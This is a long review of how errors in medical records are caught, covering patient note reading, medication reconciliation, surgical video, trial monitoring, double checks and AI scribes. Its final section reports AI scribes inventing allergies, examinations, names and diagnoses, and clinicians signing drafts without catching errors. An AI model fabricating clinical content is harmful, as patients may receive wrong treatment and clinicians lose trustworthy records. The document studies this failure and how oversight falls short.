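Patients can check a visit note against their own memory of the visit. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake, not counting spelling. Of those, 42.3% called the worst mistake serious, including 9.9% who called it very serious. About one reader in 11 therefore reported a serious mistake, and about one in 48 reported a very serious one.

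The patients' descriptions were clear enough for the researchers to classify 356 reports of very serious errors. The most common concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%), and medications or allergies (14.0%). Twenty-three patients had found notes about someone else in their record, and 12 had found left and right confused. Some said the note listed examinations that the clinician had not done, a fault that recordings and observers also revealed.

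Some of these reports had clear consequences. One patient noticed that the summary of her pathology report listed two cancerous lymph nodes while the full report listed three. Her physician had read only the summary, and the correction changed her treatment. In another patient's note, "DCIS", the abbreviation for an early breast cancer, had become "disseminated cancer", and a second physician sent condolences.

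Bell and colleagues did not check the reports against the records, and some may have been disagreements rather than errors. Only 21.7% of the invited patients answered the survey, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Patients also miss many errors. Only 9.9% of those who had read a single note reported a mistake, while Weiner's earlier team, using recordings, found an error in 90% of notes. The two studies counted different things, but a patient is unlikely to notice that a note leaves out a detail about her lungs. Smaller surveys found similar or lower overall rates. *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* found that 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records, and *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* found that 12.4% of 210 had.

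Finding a mistake helps only if someone corrects it. Some of Bell's respondents told their clinician and got a quick correction, but others tried for months or never heard back. One wrote that the error was "STILL wrong" after repeated attempts to fix it. Another reported that a note still listed her as having missed appointments after she explained that the clinic had cancelled them.

Hospitals can collect corrections by letting patients comment directly on their records. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, Bell and colleagues found that 590 of 1,655 comments (35.7%) concerned errors, missing information or disagreements, and patients often explained what the note should have said. Nearly a quarter of the comments contained complaints, some about rude treatment. Staff therefore have to sort the comments, and then decide whether the patient or the note is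 right. It costs the hospital almost nothing for patients to read their notes, but this follow-up takes staff time. Bell and colleagues did not estimate its cost or test whether reporting mistakes made later notes more accurate.

### Checking a drug list against other sources

When a patient enters hospital, someone lists the drugs she takes at home. In medication reconciliation, a clinician compares this list with other sources, such as the patient, her pharmacy and earlier records, and resolves the differences. Each source can be wrong, but a drug missing from one may appear in another.

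The review *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute or emergency medicine department improves outcomes for patients* describes a randomized trial by Becerra-Camargo and colleagues in Colombian emergency departments. When a pharmacist rather than a doctor handled medication reconciliation, the share of patients with at least one remaining discrepancy fell from 93.6% to 60.7%, and the average number of discrepancies per patient fell from 4.23 to 2.43. This 33-percentage-point drop is far larger than feedback usually achieves, perhaps because a pharmacist took over the task instead of telling a busy doctor to do it better. But most patients still had a discrepancy, and about a third of all the discrepancies were unlikely to cause harm. The trial shows that errors fell, but not that patients' health improved.

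*Rationale and design of the Multicenter Medication Reconciliation Quality Improvement Study (MARQUIS)* describes how to measure such errors at six US hospitals. A trained pharmacist takes a separate "gold standard" medication history from each patient and counts the unintended differences that could do harm.

A later project at 18 hospitals offered a toolkit of 17 measures, including clearer roles for staff and feedback on their work. According to *Implementation strategies in the context of medication reconciliation*, each hospital adopted between one and 15 of the measures. Because hospitals adopted such different numbers of measures, even a clear fall in errors would not show which ones were worth paying for. The main cost is paying pharmacists or other trained staff to take a careful history for each patient.

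### Video and automatic records

Surgeons usually write operative reports from memory. In keyhole surgery, a camera inside the body already shows the procedure on a screen, so recording it takes little extra effort.

*It's time for a minimum synoptic operation template* describes Eryigit and colleagues' study of gallbladder removals. The video adequately showed 1,005 of 1,089 surgical steps (92.3%), while the operative notes adequately described 849 (78%). Sound recordings resolved some disagreements between the two. In a small study of bowel cancer surgery, *Imaging for Quality Control*, the notes adequately described only about half of the steps, and adding video increased the adequate information by almost 50%. *Video Documentation in Thyroidectomy and an Evaluation of Operative Notes* reports completeness scores of 83.86% for thyroid operations with video and 54.47% for those with notes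 alone.

These studies show that video preserves details that reports omit, but not that patients of recorded surgeons have fewer complications. The bowel surgery researchers suspect that surgeons worked more methodically because they knew they were being recorded. If so, recording might improve the operation, but comparing video with notes can't establish that.

Videos and photographs are not always clear enough to settle a question. During a gallbladder removal, surgeons try to expose the anatomy in a particular way before cutting, to avoid injuring the bile duct. When two experts reviewed photographs from 100 operations, one judged the view adequate in 52% and the other in 45%. Someone also has to review the recordings, which may cost more than making them.

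Recording an operation as it happens doesn't guarantee a complete account. *A comparison between real-time intraoperative voice dictation and the operative report* examined 79 gallbladder removals in which surgeons dictated each step as they performed it. The dictation adequately described the freeing of the duct and artery in 61.0% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the later report, which relied on memory. But the dictation did worse on cutting the duct (77.9% against 100%) and on removing the gallbladder from the liver (68.8% against 98.7%), and the overall difference was not significant. Surgeons busy with the operation may forget to say what they are doing.

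In anaesthesia, software can record heart rate and blood pressure directly from the monitors, so staff don't have to remember them, though they still enter other details themselves. *The effect of Anesthesia Information Management Systems (AIMS) on perioperative epidural documentation* compared 100 electronic records with 97 handwritten ones on 15 details of an epidural, an injection near the spinal cord to relieve pain. The electronic records included 11 of the details more often than the handwritten ones did, and one less often. The study did not check whether the recorded details were correct.

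The best-supported advantage of automatic vital sign entry is speed. In *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, automatic entries reached the record after an average of 0.6 minutes, compared with 7.7 for manual ones. 98% of the automatic entries and 95% of the manual ones were correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings* tested whether staff caring for patients after surgery "smoothed" manual entries by writing down values that looked more normal than the monitor's. It found no clinically significant smoothing, although the manual and continuous readings often differed widely.

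### Checking trial data against hospital records

Drug trials have some of the most thorough checking in medicine. Staff at each hospital copy patient data into the trial's forms, and monitors visit to compare the forms with the original hospital records, a process called source data verification. Checking every entry takes a lot of time, so researchers have tested whether monitors can check less.

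Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned hospitals in 11 trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. In extensive monitoring, monitors checked all the data for every patient. In risk-adapted monitoring, they confirmed that each patient they checked existed and had consented, then checked other key data for a sample, often 20% or 50% of patients depending on whether the hospital had shown problems. In low-risk trials, they visited each hospital once. Separate auditors, who did not know which kind of monitoring a hospital had received, later looked for uncorrected major violations of the trial rules.

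| Result | Extensive monitoring | Risk-adapted monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom monitors reported a problem | 61.6% | 33.3% |
| The same, among patients whose data monitors fully checked | 62.0% | 64.1% |
| Audited patients with a major violation remaining | 64.2% | 59.2% |

The extensive approach found problems in nearly twice as many patients because monitors looked at more patients. But auditors still found no fewer violations afterwards. After allowing for differences between trials and hospitals, the two approaches performed almost identically, and the results rule out an advantage of more than about eight percentage points for extensive monitoring. Monitors using the extensive approach spent 2.7 times as long on site.

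Monitoring helped to repair errors. Of 432 problems with patients' consent that monitors reported, 298 were gone by the audit. Extensive monitoring may also have helped with reports of serious harm to patients. Of the reports that were late or missing, 18% were still missing under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under the risk-adapted approach. But hospitals did not make fewer errors with later patients, as they would have if they had learned from the monitors. Brosteanu and colleagues blame many of the violations on needlessly complicated trial rules, which monitoring cannot fix.

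Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021) combined this study with another and also found that the risk of a major problem was about the same with either approach (a risk ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no difference), though the estimate was imprecise. Extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much. Another study in the review tested annual visits to hospitals whose data the trial already monitored centrally. Visits raised the share of patients with a detected major problem from 3.8% to 6.4% and cost about $2.0 million extra. None of the problems missed without visits seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results. Checking every data entry also made little difference, since checking a targeted selection left 1.47% more errors.

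Risk-based monitoring visits are cheaper, but in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, visits to 43 studies still cost $166 per documented problem, and few of the problems concerned patient safety. Statisticians can also look for unusual patterns in data from all the hospitals at once. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites evidence that this improves several measures of data quality.

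In source data verification, a monitor checks that a trial's form matches its source, which is often a hospital record that a clinician wrote. This doesn't show whether the record describes the patient accurately. If the clinician's note falsely says "lungs clear" and a research nurse copies those words correctly, the data will pass even the most extensive check.

### When is a second check independent?

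In many European breast screening programmes, two specialists read every mammogram. The second reader looks at the same image as the first, so she can notice a cancer the first missed, provided she forms her own opinion.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms in the Netherlands, each read by two people who did not see each other's decisions. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers another 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers also recalled 530 healthy women for further tests, more than six for each extra cancer, which raised false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 women.

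This programme recalled a woman if either reader was concerned, so adding a reader could only increase both numbers. The additional invasive cancers were more often slow-growing types, and some might never have harmed the patient. The study therefore shows that a second reader finds more cancers, but not that fewer women die. Coolen and colleagues also mention work by Posso and colleagues in which double reading did not significantly increase detection and was not cost-effective. In the Dutch programme, an examination cost €66, of which the radiologists accounted for less than 10%, so dropping the second reader would save little.

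Some breast screening programmes let the second reader see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used data on 1.1 million women in England to examine whether this affects the second reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, second readers who could see that decision agreed 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those who could not. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, the second reader wanted one about 2.3% of the time either way.

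Knowing the first decision therefore influenced second readers somewhat, but they still often disagreed with it. The effect on patients was less clear. Centres where second readers couldn't see the first decision recalled slightly fewer women, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. But the first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, which can't be an effect of what the second reader saw later. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the centres may explain part of the result. They also cite a Dutch study in which hiding the first decision raised the share of cancers found from 76% to 83% but led to more unnecessary biopsies. Unlike the English programme, the Dutch one had no third opinion to settle disagreements.

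Hospitals also use second checks for medication, often requiring two nurses to confirm a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription herself. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence her, perhaps by announcing the dose she has already calculated. (A clinician who reads an AI's recommendation before forming her own opinion is in a similar position.)

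For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses carried out an independent check for only 36 (1.0%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). They mostly followed the rule, but the required double checks had no clear association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21) or with less serious errors. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

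This result is disappointing for primed checks, but only 36 of the required checks were independent, so the study could hardly test whether independent checks work. Where a second check was optional, nurses made one for 26.3% of doses, and errors were less likely in those doses (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may have paid more attention to checks they chose to make, or those who chose to check may have been more careful anyway.

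Other research does not settle whether double checks reduce errors. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them high-quality. According to PSNet, one of those three showed fewer errors with double checks. NursingCenter (2019) counts two with favourable results and mentions one in which double checks caught more cases of nurses using the wrong vial. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, stressing that the review revealed a shortage of good studies. That is a fair reason not to abandon independent checks, but it doesn't justify spending hours on checks where the second person has already seen the first person's answer.

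*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free second nurse among the reasons nurses seldom check independently. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best", a way to get the two signatures that hospital policy required. One nurse saw little point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting mandatory checks to riskier situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them independently.

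### How strong is the evidence for each check?

The table ranks the checks by the design and size of the studies behind them, with the strongest evidence first. A high position does not mean that a check works well.

| Check | Main evidence | Does it find errors? | Does it reduce errors? | Does it improve patients' health? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback in general | 177 randomized comparisons | Depends on the audit | Yes, with a median gain of 2.7 points in recommended care | Not shown |
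| Checking all trial data instead of a targeted sample | Randomized comparison of hospitals in 11 trials | Yes, in nearly twice as many patients | No clear extra benefit | Not shown |
| Second reader for mammograms | Two readings of 99,013 mammograms | Yes, 13% more cancers | Fewer missed cancers but more false alarms | Not shown |
| Pharmacist reconciling the drug list | One randomized trial | Yes | Yes, from 93.6% to 60.7% of patients with a discrepancy | Not shown |
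| Feedback from patients' recordings | Partly randomized study at six centres | Yes | Yes, from 67% to 72% of life problems addressed | Uncertain: fewer hospital stays, but no change in emergency visits |
| Feedback from actors' visits | Before-and-after study of 59 volunteers | Yes | Probably for care, but little change in false entries | Not shown |
| Required second medication check, usually primed | Observation of 3,563 doses | Not shown | No clear benefit | Not shown |
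| Video of operations | Small comparisons with operative notes | Yes, mostly omissions | Not shown | Not shown |
| Patients reading their notes | Surveys with unverified reports | Yes, though some reports may be disagreements | Not shown | Not shown |
| Automatic instead of manual vital signs | Small comparison with observed values | Not tested | No significant gain in accuracy, but faster entry | Not shown |

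## How accurate are notes drafted by AI, and do the clinicians who sign them catch the errors?

AI scribes draft notes from the conversation between clinician and patient, so they could include advice that clinicians often give but don't write down. They could also introduce new errors, which a clinician with little time would have to find.

### How a scribe turns a conversation into a note

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) describe a commercial scribe called Suki in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. Suki retrieves patient information from the record, transcribes the conversation, and passes both to a language model that writes a structured note.

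Some errors begin in the transcript. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that their scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". A clinician who reads the draft should spot that at once, but a mistake that produces another real drug is harder to spot. In tests by Fox and colleagues, one scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

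A note can also be wrong when the transcript is perfect, because the language model has to interpret the words. One scribe in the same tests recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinician had only said that reception would arrange it. The model may also invent details to fill gaps. When one patient's name was inaudible, the name appeared in the note as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

### Errors in a third of the notes

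Fox and colleagues published the most detailed of these error counts in August 2026. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, including two per consultation from one product. None of the consultations involved real patients. Fifty-seven were recordings of UK clinicians with actors, 45 were simulated US visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

An AI model searched each note 12 times, usually for one particular kind of error. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different companies then compared each of these candidates with the full transcript and were told to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 candidates, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of them.

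The searches overlapped, so the 618 findings represent only about 265 distinct errors. These were the five largest groups:

| Type of error | Distinct errors (approximate) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medications | 47 | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy |
| Invented name or sex | 49 | The note described a patient called John Smith as a woman |
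| Missing diagnosis | 32 | The clinician suspected gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
| Invented date | 20 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| Invented physical examination | 13 | The note of a telephone call described a rash as if the clinician had seen it |

The aspirin example came from a patient with chest pain. If the cause was a heart attack, a falsely recorded allergy could lead the next clinician to withhold a drug the patient needed.

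In the telephone example, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The scribe rewrote the patient's description as an examination finding. Two of the three products did this, across ten consultations. We can't calculate a rate because the researchers did not know how many of the other consultations were remote. Such a note would mislead a later reader in the same way as a template's false "lungs clear".

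Other products also invent content. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine of 20 scribes approved for use in Ontario made up information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed. But the tests used only two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

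The 31.3% also depends on the consultations and products that Fox and colleagues chose. The panel found errors in 43.4% of the notes from the UK recordings, but in 13.5% of those from one set of written scenarios. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the name, sex and date. Without the invented identities and dates, the overall figure falls to 24.8%. The product that received a written transcript had errors in 21.3% of its notes, while the two that received audio had errors in 40.4% and 42.3%. Errors in speech recognition may explain some of that gap, but the products differ in other ways too.

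Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician among the authors agreed with 20 of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 she saw. Their agreement gives only limited support to the findings, because the clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in to be real errors. Either the panel had rejected real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error and asks whether it is one.

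The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the study was done there. Composo stands to gain if hospitals worry about scribes and distrust the vendors' own figures. The researchers reduced this concern by publishing their prompts and the transcript evidence for every finding. But they withheld the notes and the product names, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the count.

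### How the instructions to reviewers change the error rate

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their count depended on the strictness of the review. They had the harsher of their two reviewing models rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, changing only the instruction. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate whenever the model was uncertain. The new, lenient one was to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

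| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Other model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Suppose two companies sell identical scribes. One uses the strict panel and advertises that 72% of its notes contain no errors. The other uses the lenient review and reports that fewer than 4% do. A hospital comparing the two figures would choose the first product, although the notes are the same.

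Both reviews judged the same list of candidate errors, and the lenient one upheld everything the strict panel had upheld plus 889 more. Neither figure is the true error rate, because how strict a review should be depends on what the count is for. A hospital deciding whether a scribe is dangerous may not care that a symptom appears under the wrong heading, but a clinician tidying a note before signing it might. The strict panel upheld only 4.3% of the candidates involving misplaced information, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

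The problem remains when clinicians set the standard. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real and reached an agreement of only 0.24, on the same scale as kappa.

The standard also affects which errors seem most common. Earlier audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribe errors, compared with 23.1% in this study. The panel rejected many claimed omissions because it considered the fact unimportant or found it elsewhere in the note. Human reviewers may have counted a fact as omitted when it wasn't where they expected it. The scribes in the earlier audits may also have omitted more, and nothing published lets us separate the two explanations.

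### Physicians' ratings of their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports a pilot with real patients at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

| Problem in the draft | Notes affected | Notes where it posed a serious risk if uncorrected |
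|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination (information the software made up) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Something said in the visit but misattributed or wrongly included | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |

The physicians reported no problems in 68% of the drafts. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error this serious.

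These physicians had been at the visits, which gave them an advantage over an outside reviewer. But they checked the drafts from memory, a median of 3.9 hours later, and could not report the omission of something they had forgotten. The survey also defined an omission as something the physician would have included if she had written the note herself. A physician who never records her advice about smoking would not count its absence as an omission. Researchers who compare notes with recordings would count it, so the 18% probably understates how much the drafts left out.

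The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. They may have skipped the drafts that needed the most work, or rated those drafts out of annoyance.

### AI notes compared with notes written by people

An error rate for AI notes is little help in deciding whether to use a scribe unless we know what the same clinicians' notes would have been like without it. The comparison that attracted the most attention came from the Veterans Health Administration. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits and gave the recordings to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored the notes out of 50 on a modified PDQI-9.

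A news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026) lists the scores for each visit, and HealthDay (2026) gives the same figures for back pain.

| Simulated visit | Human notes | AI notes | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low back pain | 43.8 | 20.3 | Yes |
| Chest pain, with masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | Yes |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | 38.4 | 32.8 | Yes |
| Pharmacy visit, with an accented patient | 39.6 | 36.3 | No |
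| New patient, with two accented speakers | 41.8 | 38.7 | No |

People scored higher for all five visits, but the back pain visit accounts for much of the difference. The average gap is 8.6 points with that visit and 4.9 points without it. With so few visits, one bad recording or unusual case can change the result considerably.

The human notes were also unlike the ones clinicians write at work, because these clinicians wrote from a recording, with no patient waiting outside and no need to hold a conversation while typing. Federal Practitioner reports that Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the humans were not working in a real clinic. The study shows that a person who can concentrate on a recording writes a better note than the average scribe did, but not that the same person would do so at the end of a full clinic.

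The comparison was unfair to the humans in one respect, since a clinician who had been at the visit would also remember what she saw. It also put the AI scribes at a disadvantage by comparing their unedited drafts with finished notes. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who was not involved in the study, pointed out that it did not examine the edited note that would go into the patient's record.

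Palm and colleagues also had physicians write notes from recordings, this time of 97 real outpatient visits. One outside specialist in each of five fields wrote all the human notes for that field. Two reviewers with access to the recording then judged each pair of notes without knowing which one the AI had written. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

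The researchers had ties to Suki, the company whose scribe they tested. That would be a bigger concern if the result had favored the product. The 20% is surprisingly high for specialists who could replay the recording, so the reviewers may have counted reasonable inferences as inventions. If so, both figures are too high, but they can still be compared because the reviewers applied the same standard to both kinds of note. However, only five people wrote the human notes, so the habits of a few could explain part of the difference.

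The reviewers still preferred the AI note more often than the physician's, by 47% to 39%. They rated the AI notes more thorough and better organised, but less accurate and more long-winded. The overall quality scores were almost equal, at 4.20 out of 5 for AI and 4.25 for physicians.

A smaller study, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 notes that clinicians had written in ordinary practice at an outpatient service with AI notes of the same appointments. The AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 on average and the clinicians' notes 34.6. Here too, the AI did better on thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and organisation (4.67 against 3.89), and slightly worse on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much with 18 pairs.

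In Reddy's study, by contrast, the scribes were weakest on thoroughness and organisation. The conditions in which people wrote don't seem to fully explain this. A busy clinician leaves out more than someone working undisturbed from a recording, but Palm's physicians also worked from recordings and still scored lower than the AI for thoroughness. Differences between the products, the raters and the audio quality probably matter as well.

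General practitioners who use AI scribes seem to have noticed both their strengths and their errors. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a UK survey from August 2025, 55% of 141 users rated the AI's notes better than standard notes, while 32% said errors occurred often or always. Both can be true, because a fuller note can be more useful overall and still contain a false statement. But people who disliked their scribe may have stopped using it, and would then not be among the 141.

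A randomized trial could avoid many of these problems. Fox and colleagues describe one by Lukac and colleagues (2025) that tested two scribes, with 48,349 visits in the groups that used them. The researchers measured physicians' experience and surveyed them about errors, but did not audit the notes. If they had also compared a sample of signed notes from each group with recordings of the visits, we might know whether scribes make the final record more accurate.

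### Does the signature work as a check?

Official guidance depends heavily on clinicians to catch an AI scribe's errors. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance from regulators and professional bodies, found that the documents on AI scribes agreed most clearly on the need for clinicians to verify the output. In Great Britain, according to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, an exemption that depends on that review.

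The obvious test is to plant errors in scribe drafts and count how many clinicians correct before signing. Fox and colleagues call this the natural next step but did not do it. The closest experiment used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors.

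The physicians missed most of the errors in the drafts. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

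If those ranges describe the individual drafts, about 14 physicians left a typical error in, but only about eight of them sent the draft unedited. The other six edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treats editing as a sign of careful checking would have counted those six as careful.

This experiment is only a rough guide to how well clinicians catch errors in scribes' notes. A clinician signing a note can compare the scribe's draft with her memory of the visit, so she should recognise more errors than a physician checking facts about an unfamiliar patient. But a visit note is usually longer than a message, and she may have seen a dozen other patients since. The physicians in the experiment also knew that no real patient would receive their replies.

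*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in which residents, and then attending physicians, reviewed AI summaries of patients' hospital stays. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the attending physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. The residents' lighter editing therefore didn't mean that the AI drafts were more accurate. Residents saved some of the time by leaving errors for the next reader, who in this case was looking for them.

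Editing may also do little to improve a note. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviews patients and drafts a note with a proposed diagnosis for a physician to approve. The physicians frequently edited the notes, often to shorten them. Independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits. These physicians had not taken part in the interviews, so they had less to check the notes against than a clinician using an AI scribe would.

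Some of the evidence that human review catches errors is weaker than it appears. *For the record*, a review of scribe research, says that human review makes a meaningful difference and cites a fall in the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from Zhou's study of dictation. Transcriptionists made most of that improvement before the physicians saw the text, and clinicians who use AI scribes usually have no transcriptionist.

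Careful review also takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, close to the 4.8 minutes that clinicians in the Epic study spent writing an ordinary note. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but if careful editing takes nearly as long as writing, a clinician who wants to save time has a reason to skim.

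### What clinicians change, and whether they keep checking

Clinicians correct many mistakes in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 encounters and found that the most frequent edits concerned orders such as laboratory tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Edits to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were less common, so clinicians were checking the content of the drafts at least some of the time. But a study of edits can only count the errors that clinicians noticed. Finding the rest would require comparing the signed notes with recordings.

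The amount of editing varies widely. In the Davis pilot, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) likewise found some edits so heavy that clinicians had probably restructured the whole draft, and a few cases where they changed almost nothing. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* offers one explanation. Clinicians whose work involved more complex reasoning, or more scrutiny from payers and lawyers, reported putting more effort into corrections. Some used the scribe only for the sections they trusted it to write.

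The Davis physicians signed 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) without changing a word. A good draft may need no changes, and the physicians had reported no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated, so this does not prove they were careless. It would be more worrying if the unedited notes contained as many errors as the others did before editing, but the researchers did not report whether the unedited notes contained errors. They also had editing figures for only some of the notes.

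Clinicians may check less as they grow used to a scribe. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, says people tend to monitor highly reliable automated systems poorly, and may become less vigilant over time if a system rarely makes mistakes. This is plausible, but the Davis pilot lasted only two months and reported no trend in editing. Following the same clinicians for a year would be more informative, although a fall in editing could also mean the software had improved.

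If vigilance does fall, a better scribe may not produce better signed notes. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch 80% of those errors, so 1% of signed notes are seriously wrong. If improved software lowers the share of drafts with a serious error to 2%, but clinicians relax and catch only 40% of the errors, 1.2% of signed notes are seriously wrong, slightly more than before.

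Clinicians do miss some errors in the notes they sign. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), a report by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, began after patients told the watchdog's local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. It includes several accounts from patients who noticed mistakes that a health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare herself, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. Another, however, said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

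The press reported further cases in August. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient who was told that they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe had left out the first word of the test result, "null demyelination". The resulting sentence would have looked normal to a clinician skimming the letter.

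Healthwatch England collected only 44 stories, from people who chose to send them in, so they cannot show how often this happens. It also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments probably involved no scribe. But a patient who doesn't know that software drafted her letter has less reason to check it for the mistakes software makes. In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content.

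### Are AI notes better or worse than ordinary ones?

Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether AI scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes, and the research supports that view. AI drafts are often fuller and better organised than notes written by people, although Reddy's study found the opposite. Palm's study suggests that AI drafts are also more likely to contain something nobody said. But most of these results are for unedited drafts, and the next clinician relies on the signed note.

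Comparing error rates from separate studies can't show whether AI notes are more accurate than physicians' notes. Weiner and colleagues found at least one error in 90% of physicians' notes. For AI notes, the strict panel's figure was 31.3%, which makes AI look about three times better, but the lenient review's was 96.5%, which makes it look slightly worse. Changing the standard is enough to reverse the conclusion. The physicians' notes were also signed, while the AI notes were drafts, and the two sets described different patients.

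Even a fair comparison of total errors could mislead a hospital. A scribe that records every conversation about smoking but occasionally invents an allergy might make fewer errors than a physician and still put patients at greater risk. The results may also differ between a quiet clinic and a noisy ward, and between this year's software and last year's. Palm and colleagues described their AI notes from October 2024 as somewhat outdated a year later.

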